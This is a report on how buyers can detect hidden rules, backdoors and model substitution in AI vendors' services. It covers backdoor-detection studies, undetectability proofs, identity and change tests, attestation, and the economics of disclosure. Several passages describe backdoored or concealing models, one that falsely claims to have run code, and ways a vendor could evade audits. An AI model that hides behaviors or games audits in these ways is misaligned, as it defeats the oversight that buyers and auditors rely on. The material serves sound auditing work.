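| Ordinary chat | Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% of attempts, with ten guesses each |
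| Chat and plain-text continuation | Sheshadri and colleagues | 58.0% of attempts, with ten guesses each |
| Activations, without retraining | Taylor and colleagues | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Activations and retraining | Taylor and colleagues | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Weights, and a list containing the trigger | Hughes and colleagues | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
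| Weights, original model and harmless versions | Khilar | 14 of 14 triggers; 0 of 8 when the trainer knew the method |

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Better tools will not find every backdoor, because some are provably undetectable. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell an applicant how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

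In their notation, honest training produces a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. The dishonest company produces a different classifier, h̃, together with a key. For any input x, the key lets its holder compute a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, so the definition excludes searches that would take impractically long.

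The company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier if the auditor can only submit inputs and read outputs. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that only someone with the key can produce, but that a program can check. The company adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the input. An auditor without the key cannot forge a signature, and so cannot find any input on which the backdoored and clean models differ, even with the clean model available for comparison.

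Giving the auditor the weights and the training data does not always help. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for certain simple networks whose internal features come from random numbers. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For one type of network, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves recovering a hidden pattern from noisy data.

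*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this second proof covers only networks with a single layer. A later construction would extend to language models, but it needs a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers a large class of deeper networks. Its backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not help an auditor tell them apart. But its backdoor is more limited, since it only lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs.

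A buyer therefore cannot certify through any amount of outside testing that an untrusted vendor's model has no backdoor. A contract can reasonably treat a clean test result as evidence, but not as proof. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could instead prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. This would take the trainer considerably more work than the training alone. It also suits a buyer who specified the procedure and only rented the computers, whereas AI vendors mostly sell their own expertise.

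Auditors have a better chance of finding ordinary business rules than the backdoors in the theorem. Those backdoors stay hidden because the inputs that activate them almost never occur by chance. A rule that steers customers toward a partner's product has to act on requests that customers actually make, and an auditor can make the same requests. A defense ministry that fears sabotage should therefore worry about the theorem more than an agency that suspects favoritism.

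A vendor that installs a trigger only by training on labeled examples also has less room to hide it. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If the model learned from those examples which inputs should activate the behavior, an auditor with an equally large set of labeled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the rule too.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). When the secret rule was simple, the attacker's model followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule depended on a long random key, neither the model nor the reconstruction did better than chance. But the auditor started with thousands of inputs already sorted by whether they activate the rule, and Kaneko concedes that having the weights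 doesn't by itself provide these. A buyer might collect some after a series of incidents, but not before signing a contract. The argument also doesn't apply if the vendor edits the weights directly or puts the rule in software outside the model.

### How many questions an auditor would need

When a rule does act on ordinary requests, the auditor's difficulty is mostly one of numbers. If a rule affects a share p of requests and an auditor submits n random ones, the chance of triggering it at least once is

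1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic expected the original Fable 5 safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 10,000 random requests would be affected. An auditor with a modest budget can send that many.

Triggering a silent rule once tells the auditor nothing, though, because one poor answer looks like any other. The auditor needs enough affected answers to show that they are worse on average. Suppose the unrestricted model gets 80% of the relevant questions right and the restricted one gets 70%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The standard formula for the number of questions to put to each version is

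n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The auditor would have to send about 970,000 random requests to collect 290 affected answers.

Even that number holds only if the auditor can pick out the affected answers afterwards. Otherwise, the auditor would have to compare the versions' averages across all answers. The rule lowers that average by only 0.003 percentage points, so detecting the change would take about 2.8 billion requests to each version.

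An auditor who guesses the topic correctly needs only the 290 questions. A partly correct guess requires more, because questions that don't trigger the rule dilute the difference. If half of the auditor's questions trigger the rule, the gap shrinks to five points and the auditor needs about 1,100 questions. If one in ten does, the auditor needs about 26,000. This is a practical reason to insist on precise trigger categories in a disclosure form. A buyer told that a rule covers "pretraining pipelines and chip design" can test it with a few hundred questions, but a buyer told that it covers "some technical requests" might need tens of thousands.

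An auditor with no disclosure could still test a list of suspected topics. With 20 topics and the same 5% standard for each, a false alarm would be likely even if the vendor were honest. To keep the risk at 5% for the whole list, the auditor would need about 550 questions per topic, or 11,000 for each version. That is practical, but it would not detect hidden behavior on topics missing from the list.

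A harsher rule is much easier to detect. If the restricted model's success rate fell from 80% to 40%, just over 20 questions would be enough. A vendor that wanted to avoid detection would therefore do better to weaken answers only slightly, which can still matter to a customer who relies on thousands of them.

All these results depend on the auditor having an unrestricted version of the model to compare with, which a buyer usually doesn't have. Without one, the buyer can't tell whether a success rate of 70% reflects the model's real ability in the subject or a restriction on it.

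Sometimes the auditor can create the comparison, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1 by removing an irrelevant mention of Tibet from the prompt. An auditor who suspects that a vendor treats government customers differently can send identical questions from two accounts, if the vendor can't tell that both belong to the auditor.

This is not possible with the Fable 5 rule, because its trigger was the task itself, and removing language-model development from a question about it leaves a different question. The auditor could compare Fable 5 with a competitor's model, but a ten-point gap between two vendors' products has many innocent explanations. Claude Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, would have been a better comparison for the few partners with access, but any of the safeguards that differed between the two might have caused a gap.

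Switching a disclosed rule on and off would show what effect it has. This test would be hard to run on an undisclosed rule, because the auditor would be asking the vendor to switch off something the vendor says does not exist. The auditor would also need assurance that the version being tested is the one customers receive.

### How far planted behaviors resemble vendors' policies

Planted behaviors are a reasonable substitute for a policy that a vendor deliberately trains into a model and conceals. Taylor and colleagues say their weakened models represent a malicious developer that wants to fool its evaluators. But planted behaviors are a poor substitute for policies outside the weights, such as the prompt changes and steering vectors that Anthropic named for the Fable 5 safeguard. A scan of the weights would have found neither, so the methods with the highest success rates in these experiments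 might well have missed the best-documented hidden policy.

Another reason for caution is that nobody has shown that these methods work on the largest commercial models. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than half a billion. Khilar also cites a study of a different weights-based detector. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect, that detector's score dropped from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

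The experiments could understate or overstate how easily an auditor would find a vendor's hidden behavior. Researchers often train their models not to confess. A vendor may not have done so, in which case an auditor might learn of a rule just by asking the model. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behavior added by brief extra training may be easier to find than one that developed gradually. Every model in their collection also had a hidden behavior, and their investigator had to make ten guesses about each model. It would presumably have made ten guesses about an honest model too, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such an audit would accuse an innocent vendor.

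The evidence most relevant to real products comes from behavior that nobody planted for an experiment. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for political censorship in Chinese models, among other things. They trained a second, trusted model to reproduce the tested model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learned the tested model's everyday behavior but not how it handled rare subjects. The researchers then ran 518 groups of new prompts through both models and ranked the groups by how much the activations differed.

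For Qwen 2.5, the groups related to censorship ranked well above chance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the better of two scoring methods reached 0.54, against 0.16 for a random order. The auditor did not have to name a topic in advance, but the researchers made sure the 518 groups included some subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would. An auditor's collection might include no subject close to a rule about an obscure supplier.

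In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a method that requires the auditor to suspect a behavior but not to know its trigger. They train a model on blatant examples of the behavior while allowing only a small share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behavior learns to show it openly with less training. They tried this on a newer Qwen model that sometimes pretends to have run code, a habit their ordinary test prompts had not revealed. Changing 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the effect of full training. The same training produced no effect for two behaviors that the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

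Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also cannot show whether the vendor intended the behavior, so it would not separate a hidden policy from an accident like the goblins. It does have a practical advantage, because the auditor may not need the weights. Some vendors already let customers retrain a model on the vendor's servers, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting those services for audits. A government buyer could ask for that option in a contract and have an auditor test for commercial favoritism, for example, while the weights stayed with the vendor.

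## Tests of whether the deployed service matches what was disclosed

Once a vendor has disclosed which model, prompt and rules it uses, an auditor can compare the running service with that description, which is easier than searching for undisclosed behavior. Most published tests check only whether the service uses the named model. They work well when a reseller substitutes a cheaper model on every request, but much less well when it does so on a small share of requests. Few can show whether a vendor has added a rule around the right model.

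### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test that later studies have attacked, reused and tried to improve. The auditor sends 20 to 25 prompts to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers to each prompt from each source. A program counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same character in the same position. If answers from the same source match better than answers from different sources, the service probably isn't running the same model in the same way. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and repeat the measurement to see how large a gap chance alone could produce.

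In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves one model) at nine companies. All served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights, including every Perplexity endpoint, while every Microsoft Azure endpoint passed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A failure doesn't prove fraud, because it could result from a bug or from quantization, the common practice of storing weights at lower precision to save memory. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that would affect answers, and some endpoints' answers differed from those of Meta's version as much as a different model's would have.

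Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a company could easily evade this test. When a service used a quantized model for only a fifth of its answers, the test did no better than chance. The classifiers they trained to tell quantized models from the originals also did no better than chance. A buyer can't rely on checking for identical answers either. Even with randomness switched off, commercial services never exactly reproduced the output of a local copy of the same model on 100 questions, because different hardware and software round numbers differently.

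The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and for a closed model the only one available is usually the developer's own service. That is enough for an agency that buys Claude or GPT through a reseller and wants to check the reseller. But if the developer wrote the hidden rule, its own service will follow the rule too, and the test will show no difference.

### One test, step by step

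*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts so obscure that models disagree about them to test a relay, a company that passes customers' requests on to someone else's model. The paper includes figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The auditor first asks the official service to propose obscure facts with numerical answers, such as the height of a little-known mountain. The auditor then asks about each fact several times with different prompts and settings, and keeps the questions that always get the same answer. A consistent wrong answer is useful too, because another model is unlikely to make the same mistake. For Sonnet, this left 224 questions.

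The auditor then puts those questions to the official service again to see how often its new answers contradict its earlier ones. Sonnet's did on 1.3% of the questions, or about three. Because that count is small, the true rate could be higher, so Fang and colleagues use the upper end of a 99% confidence bound, about 4.4%.

Finally, the auditor asks the suspect service the same questions and counts the answers that differ from the stored ones. With n valid answers, k mismatches and a permitted error rate p₀, the auditor calculates

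P(X ≥ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, p₀),

and flags the service if the result is below 5%. For 224 questions and a rate of 4.4%, the chance of 16 or more mismatches is about 4%, so a service fails at 16. One relay's "Sonnet 4.6" differed on 13.4% of the questions, about 30 of them, and failed. Another differed on 5.4%, about 12, and passed.

Fang and colleagues caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money or effort, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest services. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions. Relays that send only some requests to another model are harder to catch. In simulations, the share of requests sent to another model had to reach 15% to 55%, depending on the two models, before the test detected the substitution 95% of the time. Anthropic forecast that the original Fable 5 safeguard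 would affect 0.03% of traffic, which is 1/500 of the lowest share in that range.

| Study | Endpoints tested | Questions per audit | Failed | Errors on known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31, at nine companies | 20 to 25, with about ten answers each | 11 | Missed 23% of altered models in the median case |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, at three unofficial resellers | A fixed set | 11 | Missed 5%; 3% false alarms |
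| Fang and colleagues | 28, at six relays | 224 to 681 | 7 | Missed 0 of 155; 0 of 16 false alarms |

### The right model with the wrong behavior

The middle row of the table comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of resellers that offer well-known models without the developers' permission. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of the popular ones. An endpoint sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

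The true failure rate may be lower than 11 in 24. Zhang and colleagues identified models with a tool called LLMmap, which had a 3% false-alarm rate in their own trial. But Fang and colleagues got false alarms from it in 5 of 16 tests of honest services. They were promoting a rival method and had to adapt LLMmap to their purpose, so its true false-alarm rate may lie between those two figures.

Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash matter more to a buyer worried about hidden policies. The fingerprint matched the advertised model at all three resellers, so a buyer who checked only the model's identity would have approved them all. Yet the model answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the resellers, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

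Tests of a model's identity are often designed to ignore differences in the system prompt. Fang and colleagues wanted to avoid accusing an honest relay that had only added a customer-service prompt, so they chose questions whose answers don't change when the system prompt does. Their test raised no false alarms in 30 trials with various prompts and settings, but for the same reason it would probably pass a service whose prompt contained a secret sales rule. *API-TAIL* (2026) also allows for default system prompts. In the same 30 trials, the method of Gao and colleagues flagged 29 honest services. A relay could fairly call those false alarms, but a buyer who had been promised a particular system prompt might want to know about all of them.

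### Watching for changes

A service that matches its disclosure during an audit may no longer match it a week later. To detect changes, a buyer can compare new test results with its own earlier ones. This requires no trusted copy of the model and works even on the developer's own service, but running the test repeatedly is expensive.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It requests a single token and records the probabilities the service reports for it, which is enough to detect one step of additional training. The test can't be used on the many services that don't report probabilities.

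*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only the text it returns. At the lowest randomness setting, a model nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, and the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it always starts with the same one. To find such prompts, the auditor sends random ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The researchers tested the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and it costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text.

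An alarm shows that something changed, but the change could be in the weights, the system prompt or just the graphics chip. The method is also likely to miss a rule that applies to only one topic. A new line in the system prompt becomes part of every request, so it could well break a tie somewhere. But a classifier that triggers a steering vector only for questions about chip design would not affect the random prompts, so their ties would remain.

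### How users noticed the decline in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had become worse. The engineer Stella Laurenzo published the most detailed evidence. According to InfoQ (2026), she analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had begun editing code straight away instead of studying it first, and that its recorded reasoning had become shallower.

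In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that the tool's quality had declined and gave three causes. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages. This made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

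The faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves (Willison, 2026), and Anthropic reported that API customers were unaffected. A test of model identity on the API would have passed throughout. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that can estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts, but it deliberately excludes changes in reasoning effort because a reseller that bills by the token earns nothing extra from them.

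Anthropic's own tests missed the problems too. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, so a benchmark that starts a new session each time would not trigger it. Weeks of testing had shown no harm from the length limit, but one test in a broader set that Anthropic ran later showed a 3% drop. A buyer would have struggled to detect a drop that small. If accuracy fell from 80% to 77%, a buyer would have needed about 2,900 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

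Users correctly noticed a problem before Anthropic could reproduce it, but they could not separate its three overlapping causes or tell whether it was an accident or a decision to save money. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account matches the symptoms Laurenzo described but does not confirm all her claims.

Disclosure would have been of limited help. Anthropic had explained one of the changes, the lower effort setting, in a message inside the program, so Goldman was only partly right that it had made them quietly. Most users kept the new default and still felt that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic could also have accurately disclosed the length limit as "keep messages short", but few customers would have guessed that it made the code worse.

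### Hashes, attestation and proofs

A vendor can offer stronger evidence than outside tests provide by committing to particular files. The simplest way is to give the buyer a cryptographic hash of each file, like those in an SBOM. Nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. Suppose a vendor hands over the hash of its system prompt when it signs the contract. In a later dispute, an auditor can hash the prompt the vendor shows and check that the two hashes match, so the vendor can't pass off a rewritten prompt as the original. If the prompt is short enough to guess, the vendor should add random text before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash. Hashing takes very little effort, but it doesn't show that the service ever loaded the file.

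Hardware attestation lets a buyer check whether the deployed service loaded the promised software and weights. A suitable chip hashes them as it loads them and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the promised one. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests running at once, the chip produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. Those slowdowns are small, but the test provides little evidence about a frontier model spread over many chips.

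Someone independent still has to inspect the software and confirm that its hash is correct, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Nvidia also excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is a bigger weakness when the vendor owns the machine than when a separate cloud company does.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on trusting a chip. The vendor commits to its weights, using a method such as a hash, and sends a proof along with an answer. The proof shows that the committed model produced the answer but reveals nothing about the weights. Until recently, this was practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an older system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

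Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented a much more capable system called FlashProve. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) put the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary use. Solberg, who built a competing system, lists FlashProve's limits in *Sable* (2026). By default, a proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a passage of 1,024 tokens. An optional setting covers a whole reply, but by a looser standard, and a reply the vendor cuts short still passes as complete.

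Solberg's system covers every token, the point where the reply stops, and the random choices made while generating it. For a model with 32 billion parameters, proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics card and costs 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

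Both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding differs from machine to machine. A vendor would have to serve customers this slightly different version. In Solberg's tests, its most likely next token matched the original model's at 86% of positions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid replacing the model. Song also tries to cover the hidden prompt and the amount of reasoning, which would suit a behavioral disclosure better. So far, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters takes about 450 seconds of chip time.

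A vendor could record its answers and let the buyer choose afterwards which ones it must prove. At 95 times the normal cost, proving one answer in a thousand would add less than 10% to the computing bill. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking fewer than one request in 100,000, which would slow an honest service by less than 1%. Random checks are good at finding frequent cheating. If another model wrote 1% of the answers, 300 proofs would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. For a rule as rare as the Fable 5 safeguard, the same chance would take about 10,000 proofs, unless the buyer picked requests on the suspected topic.

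Hashes, attestation and proofs can show at most that the vendor used the files it declared, not that it accurately described what those files do. If Anthropic had committed only to Fable 5's weights, a steering vector added while the model ran would have made the proof fail. If it had committed to the whole serving program, including the classifier and steering vector, every deliberately weakened answer would have come with a valid proof. A preference trained into the weights would pass in either case. These methods are still useful once an auditor has examined a rule, because they let the buyer confirm months later that the vendor is running the same files.

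### What a buyer can do now

Few vendors are likely to offer such proofs soon, so most buyers will have to rely on simpler checks. They can start by asking for a pinned version, which is a dated release that the vendor agrees not to alter. The Claude Code case shows that pinning the model alone is not enough, so the agreement should also cover the application, the system prompt and the classifiers. The buyer should also set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, because a vendor can change a default for everyone who never chose a value.

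Logs that record which model answered each request help trace faults, but the buyer may have to switch them on. Amazon Bedrock, which serves models from several developers, leaves request logging off by default, according to noze. Even when logging is on, the log is only the vendor's own record unless attested software writes it.

With notice of changes, the buyer knows when to test again. Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to release riskier changes gradually. A contract could require the vendor to share those results. It should also require notice of every prompt change, even those the vendor considers harmless, because Anthropic mistakenly believed the length limit was harmless.

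The buyer also needs to run its own tests on the production system that its staff use, and GSA's clause gives federal agencies the right to do so. A sensible routine would combine a short daily check for any change with a longer set of questions about the agency's real work, which staff would repeat after every alarm or notice. Some of those tests should resume old sessions and continue long ones, as employees do.

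A vendor's system might answer test questions differently from ordinary ones if it can recognize them. Cai and colleagues point out that a company could answer well-known benchmark questions with the advertised model and everything else with a cheaper one. Ordinary maintenance, such as storing answers to frequent questions, could have a similar effect. Fang and colleagues admit that their test fails against a relay that recognizes its questions perfectly, but they can easily write new ones, and rephrasing the questions as ordinary requests did not weaken the test.

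Buyers can reduce the risk of vendors gaming the tests by keeping their questions private, replacing them regularly and sending them from the accounts their staff already use. An agency could draw many of the questions from real employee requests, with personal details removed. It could also compare scores on public and private questions of similar difficulty. A large gap would show that the public score is a poor guide to what the agency is getting, but it would not prove gaming, because the model may have seen the public questions during training.

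## How vendors could comply on paper, and what would deter them

A buyer can test a disclosure only if it is precise, and a vendor can keep it vague without writing anything false. According to a well-known argument in economics, vagueness shouldn't help the vendor, because buyers will assume the worst about whatever it leaves out.

### Why silence should give a vendor away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrated the argument with a seller of boxed apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box and can be vague about the number, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes the box is empty. A seller who foresees this gives the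 exact number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) likewise found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to the product.

Economists use the term "unraveling" for a process in which vendors disclose one after another, starting with the best. Suppose five AI services are worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 per user per month to an agency, after allowing for any hidden rules. If no vendor discloses anything, the agency can't tell the services apart and will pay the average, $60. That is less than the two best services are worth, so their vendors disclose. The other three services are worth $40 on average, so the $60 vendor discloses too. That leaves an average of $30, so the $40 vendor discloses. Only the worst vendor stays silent, and the agency can work out that its service is worth $20.

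If AI vendors behaved like this, buyers would hardly need a disclosure requirement. But sellers in many markets stay silent, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin's 2010 review of the research, treats the reasons as one of its main questions.

### Where the argument fails for AI services

Grossman's argument covers only claims that a buyer can check afterwards at almost no cost, such as the number of oranges in a box. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. An AI vendor's claim to have no hidden sales rule is clear enough, but outside tests can't confirm it. A vendor that has such a rule can make the same claim, so the honest vendor gains little by making it.

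Grossman also assumed that sellers can explain their product cheaply. Copying out a line of a system prompt costs a vendor almost nothing, but the vendor has to pay staff to measure how often the line takes effect and how much it changes the model's answers.

Buyers must also notice when a seller is silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI buyers rarely get such feedback, because a hidden rule that works as intended stays hidden. A VoxEU column concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A standard form would do this, since a blank next to "User told?"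 is much easier to notice than a paragraph missing from a system card.

The argument also assumes that vendors know the value of what they are selling. Suppose there are now ten vendors, two at each of the five values, and one in each pair hasn't tested its service well enough to know its value, so it has nothing to disclose. The informed vendors at $100, $80 and $60 still disclose. The other seven stay silent, and their services are worth about $51 on average. The informed vendors at $40 and $20 now do better by staying silent, because the agency can't distinguish them from the vendors that don't know their value. An AI vendor can plausibly claim not to know, because no developer knows everything that training has put into its model.

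A vendor may also leave a disclosure blank for innocent reasons, so a buyer who treats every blank as an admission of wrongdoing will sometimes be wrong. In *Silence is Safest*, Bond and Zeng (2018) consider sellers who don't know what their audience wants. A strict filter on medical advice might reassure a school and annoy a hospital, so a vendor that sells to both may prefer not to mention it. Bond and Zeng also cite a finding that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants somewhat below them do so to stand out from worse ones.

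The result does not depend on competition, since Grossman proved it for a monopolist. Competition can in fact discourage disclosure. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed that a firm may withhold information even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers can be more sensitive to price, which forces competing firms to cut their prices. Two AI vendors whose forms showed nearly identical services might face this problem.

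The argument depends on buyers paying less, or buying elsewhere, when a vendor leaves a disclosure blank. An agency paying a list price can't reduce it for that reason, but it can score the vendor's bid lower, which has a similar effect if another bidder is good enough to win.

### Saying little without lying

Few vendors have had to complete a form on conditional behavior, so most of the examples here are invented. For example, a reseller's AI assistant might steer government purchasing staff toward the reseller's own cloud storage.

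The simplest trick is vague wording, such as "answers may reflect business considerations". Buyers in Grossman's model would assume the worst quality consistent with that statement. A contract can require the agency to do the same when scoring bids, by treating an entry that could describe several effects as declaring the most severe one. A vendor with a mild policy would then have a reason to describe it precisely.

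The reseller could also describe the storage rule clearly in entry 212 of 400, where it would be as easy to miss as the original Fable 5 rule was in its long system card. An agency can require a one-page summary of all rules that weaken answers or favor someone without the user being told, and a machine-readable list so that staff can pick out those rules themselves.

A special government version is harder to judge. The reseller might remove the storage rule from the product it sells to agencies, keep it in the commercial product, and truthfully report that the government version has no such rule. The agency gets what it asked for, but unlike the accessibility rules, its demand no longer improves the product everyone else uses. Its own staff may also still encounter the commercial version inside another company's software. If the reseller later merges the two versions to save money, the form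 it already filed becomes false. The agency should therefore require a list of every difference in behavior between the versions.

The reseller could also move the rule from the prompt into training. It would delete "recommend our storage first" and then train the model on a few thousand sample conversations in which the assistant recommends the reseller's storage first. The prompt it shows the agency would no longer contain the rule. A buyer can counter this by asking about effects on the assistant's behavior, whatever their source, and by requiring the vendor to put the same comparison questions to the model before and after each round of training. If the assistant still recommends the reseller's storage just as often after the line is deleted, the agency can ask why. The vendor should also keep the earlier version available to an auditor, because nobody can repeat the comparison without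 it.

A hidden preference can go undisclosed if the company that knows about it isn't the one that signs the disclosure form. Suppose a developer trained a preference into the model under a marketing deal, and the reseller truthfully states that it knows of no such preference, while the developer signs nothing. The developer could instead send its own form directly to the agency, without revealing its secrets to the reseller. The reseller's form should name any supplier that refused to answer, so that the agency knows whom to ask, even if it doesn't yet know what the developer did.

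Periodic reports can miss short-lived changes. If a contract required quarterly updates, the reseller could switch the storage rule on a week after one report and off a week before the next. The Fable 5 rule lasted about two days, so quarterly reports could have missed it even if the vendor had no bad intent. A contract could instead require the vendor to give the buyer a dated log of every prompt change, with a separate alert for any change serious enough to need its own entry.

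Choosing not to test is the hardest tactic to counter, because a disclosure duty can encourage it. Suppose a vendor's service is equally likely to be worth $100 or $20, and the vendor must report whatever it learns. If it tests, it will receive $60 on average. If it doesn't, buyers who know it hasn't tested will pay $60 anyway, so even a cheap test loses money. When disclosure is voluntary, the vendor can profit from testing because it can advertise a good result and hide a bad one.

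Buyers can restore the incentive to test by paying less for an untested service, or they can require particular tests. An agency could require the vendor to ask the model the same questions while changing the customer's name and swapping the names of competing suppliers, and to submit the results. The vendor could still miss a rule that these questions don't trigger, but a vendor that hadn't run the tests would be in breach of contract.

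### What vendors could fairly keep back

Vendors can reasonably keep exact triggers secret, because people could use them to get around safety controls. Disclosing only the category of request and the policy's effect avoids most of this harm. For example, a vendor could disclose that "requests for working attack code go to a weaker model, and the user sees a notice." An attacker would learn little from this that they wouldn't learn the first time they saw the notice.

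This compromise works less well for silent safeguards. If a vendor discloses that it quietly weakens answers about nerve agents, someone planning an attack will know to check those answers elsewhere. A list of categories also reveals what it omits, so a vendor that lists virology and toxicology but not plant diseases may show a saboteur where to try next. Broader categories, such as "biological threats", would help. For a silent control against mass harm, the vendor could disclose the category to the buyer or an auditor and leave it out of the public version.

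Less detailed grades can even produce more information overall. *Coarse Grades*, a study of certification, shows that mediocre firms are more willing to take part when broad grades group them with better ones. Under plausible conditions, a pass-or-fail grade conveys the most information. The result depends on firms being free to stay out, so it applies better to an agency that rewards disclosure than to one that requires it.

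A disclosure form can still allow answers that are too vague. "Less effective answer" would describe both a rule that lowers accuracy by two points and one that lowers it by 40. If vendors had to say whether the loss was under 5 points, between 5 and 20, or above 20, a buyer could tell those rules apart, and an attacker would learn nothing about how to avoid either. The trigger category also has to be narrow enough to test, and "requests about computing" would be too broad.

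Some of what vendors withhold is a trade secret, such as a classifier's training examples and exact wording, which can take months to develop and which a rival would like to copy. But a rule that puts the seller's own storage first takes no technical skill to write. A general exemption for trade secrets, like the one in GSA's June draft, could cover both, so a contract should name the entries a vendor may withhold.

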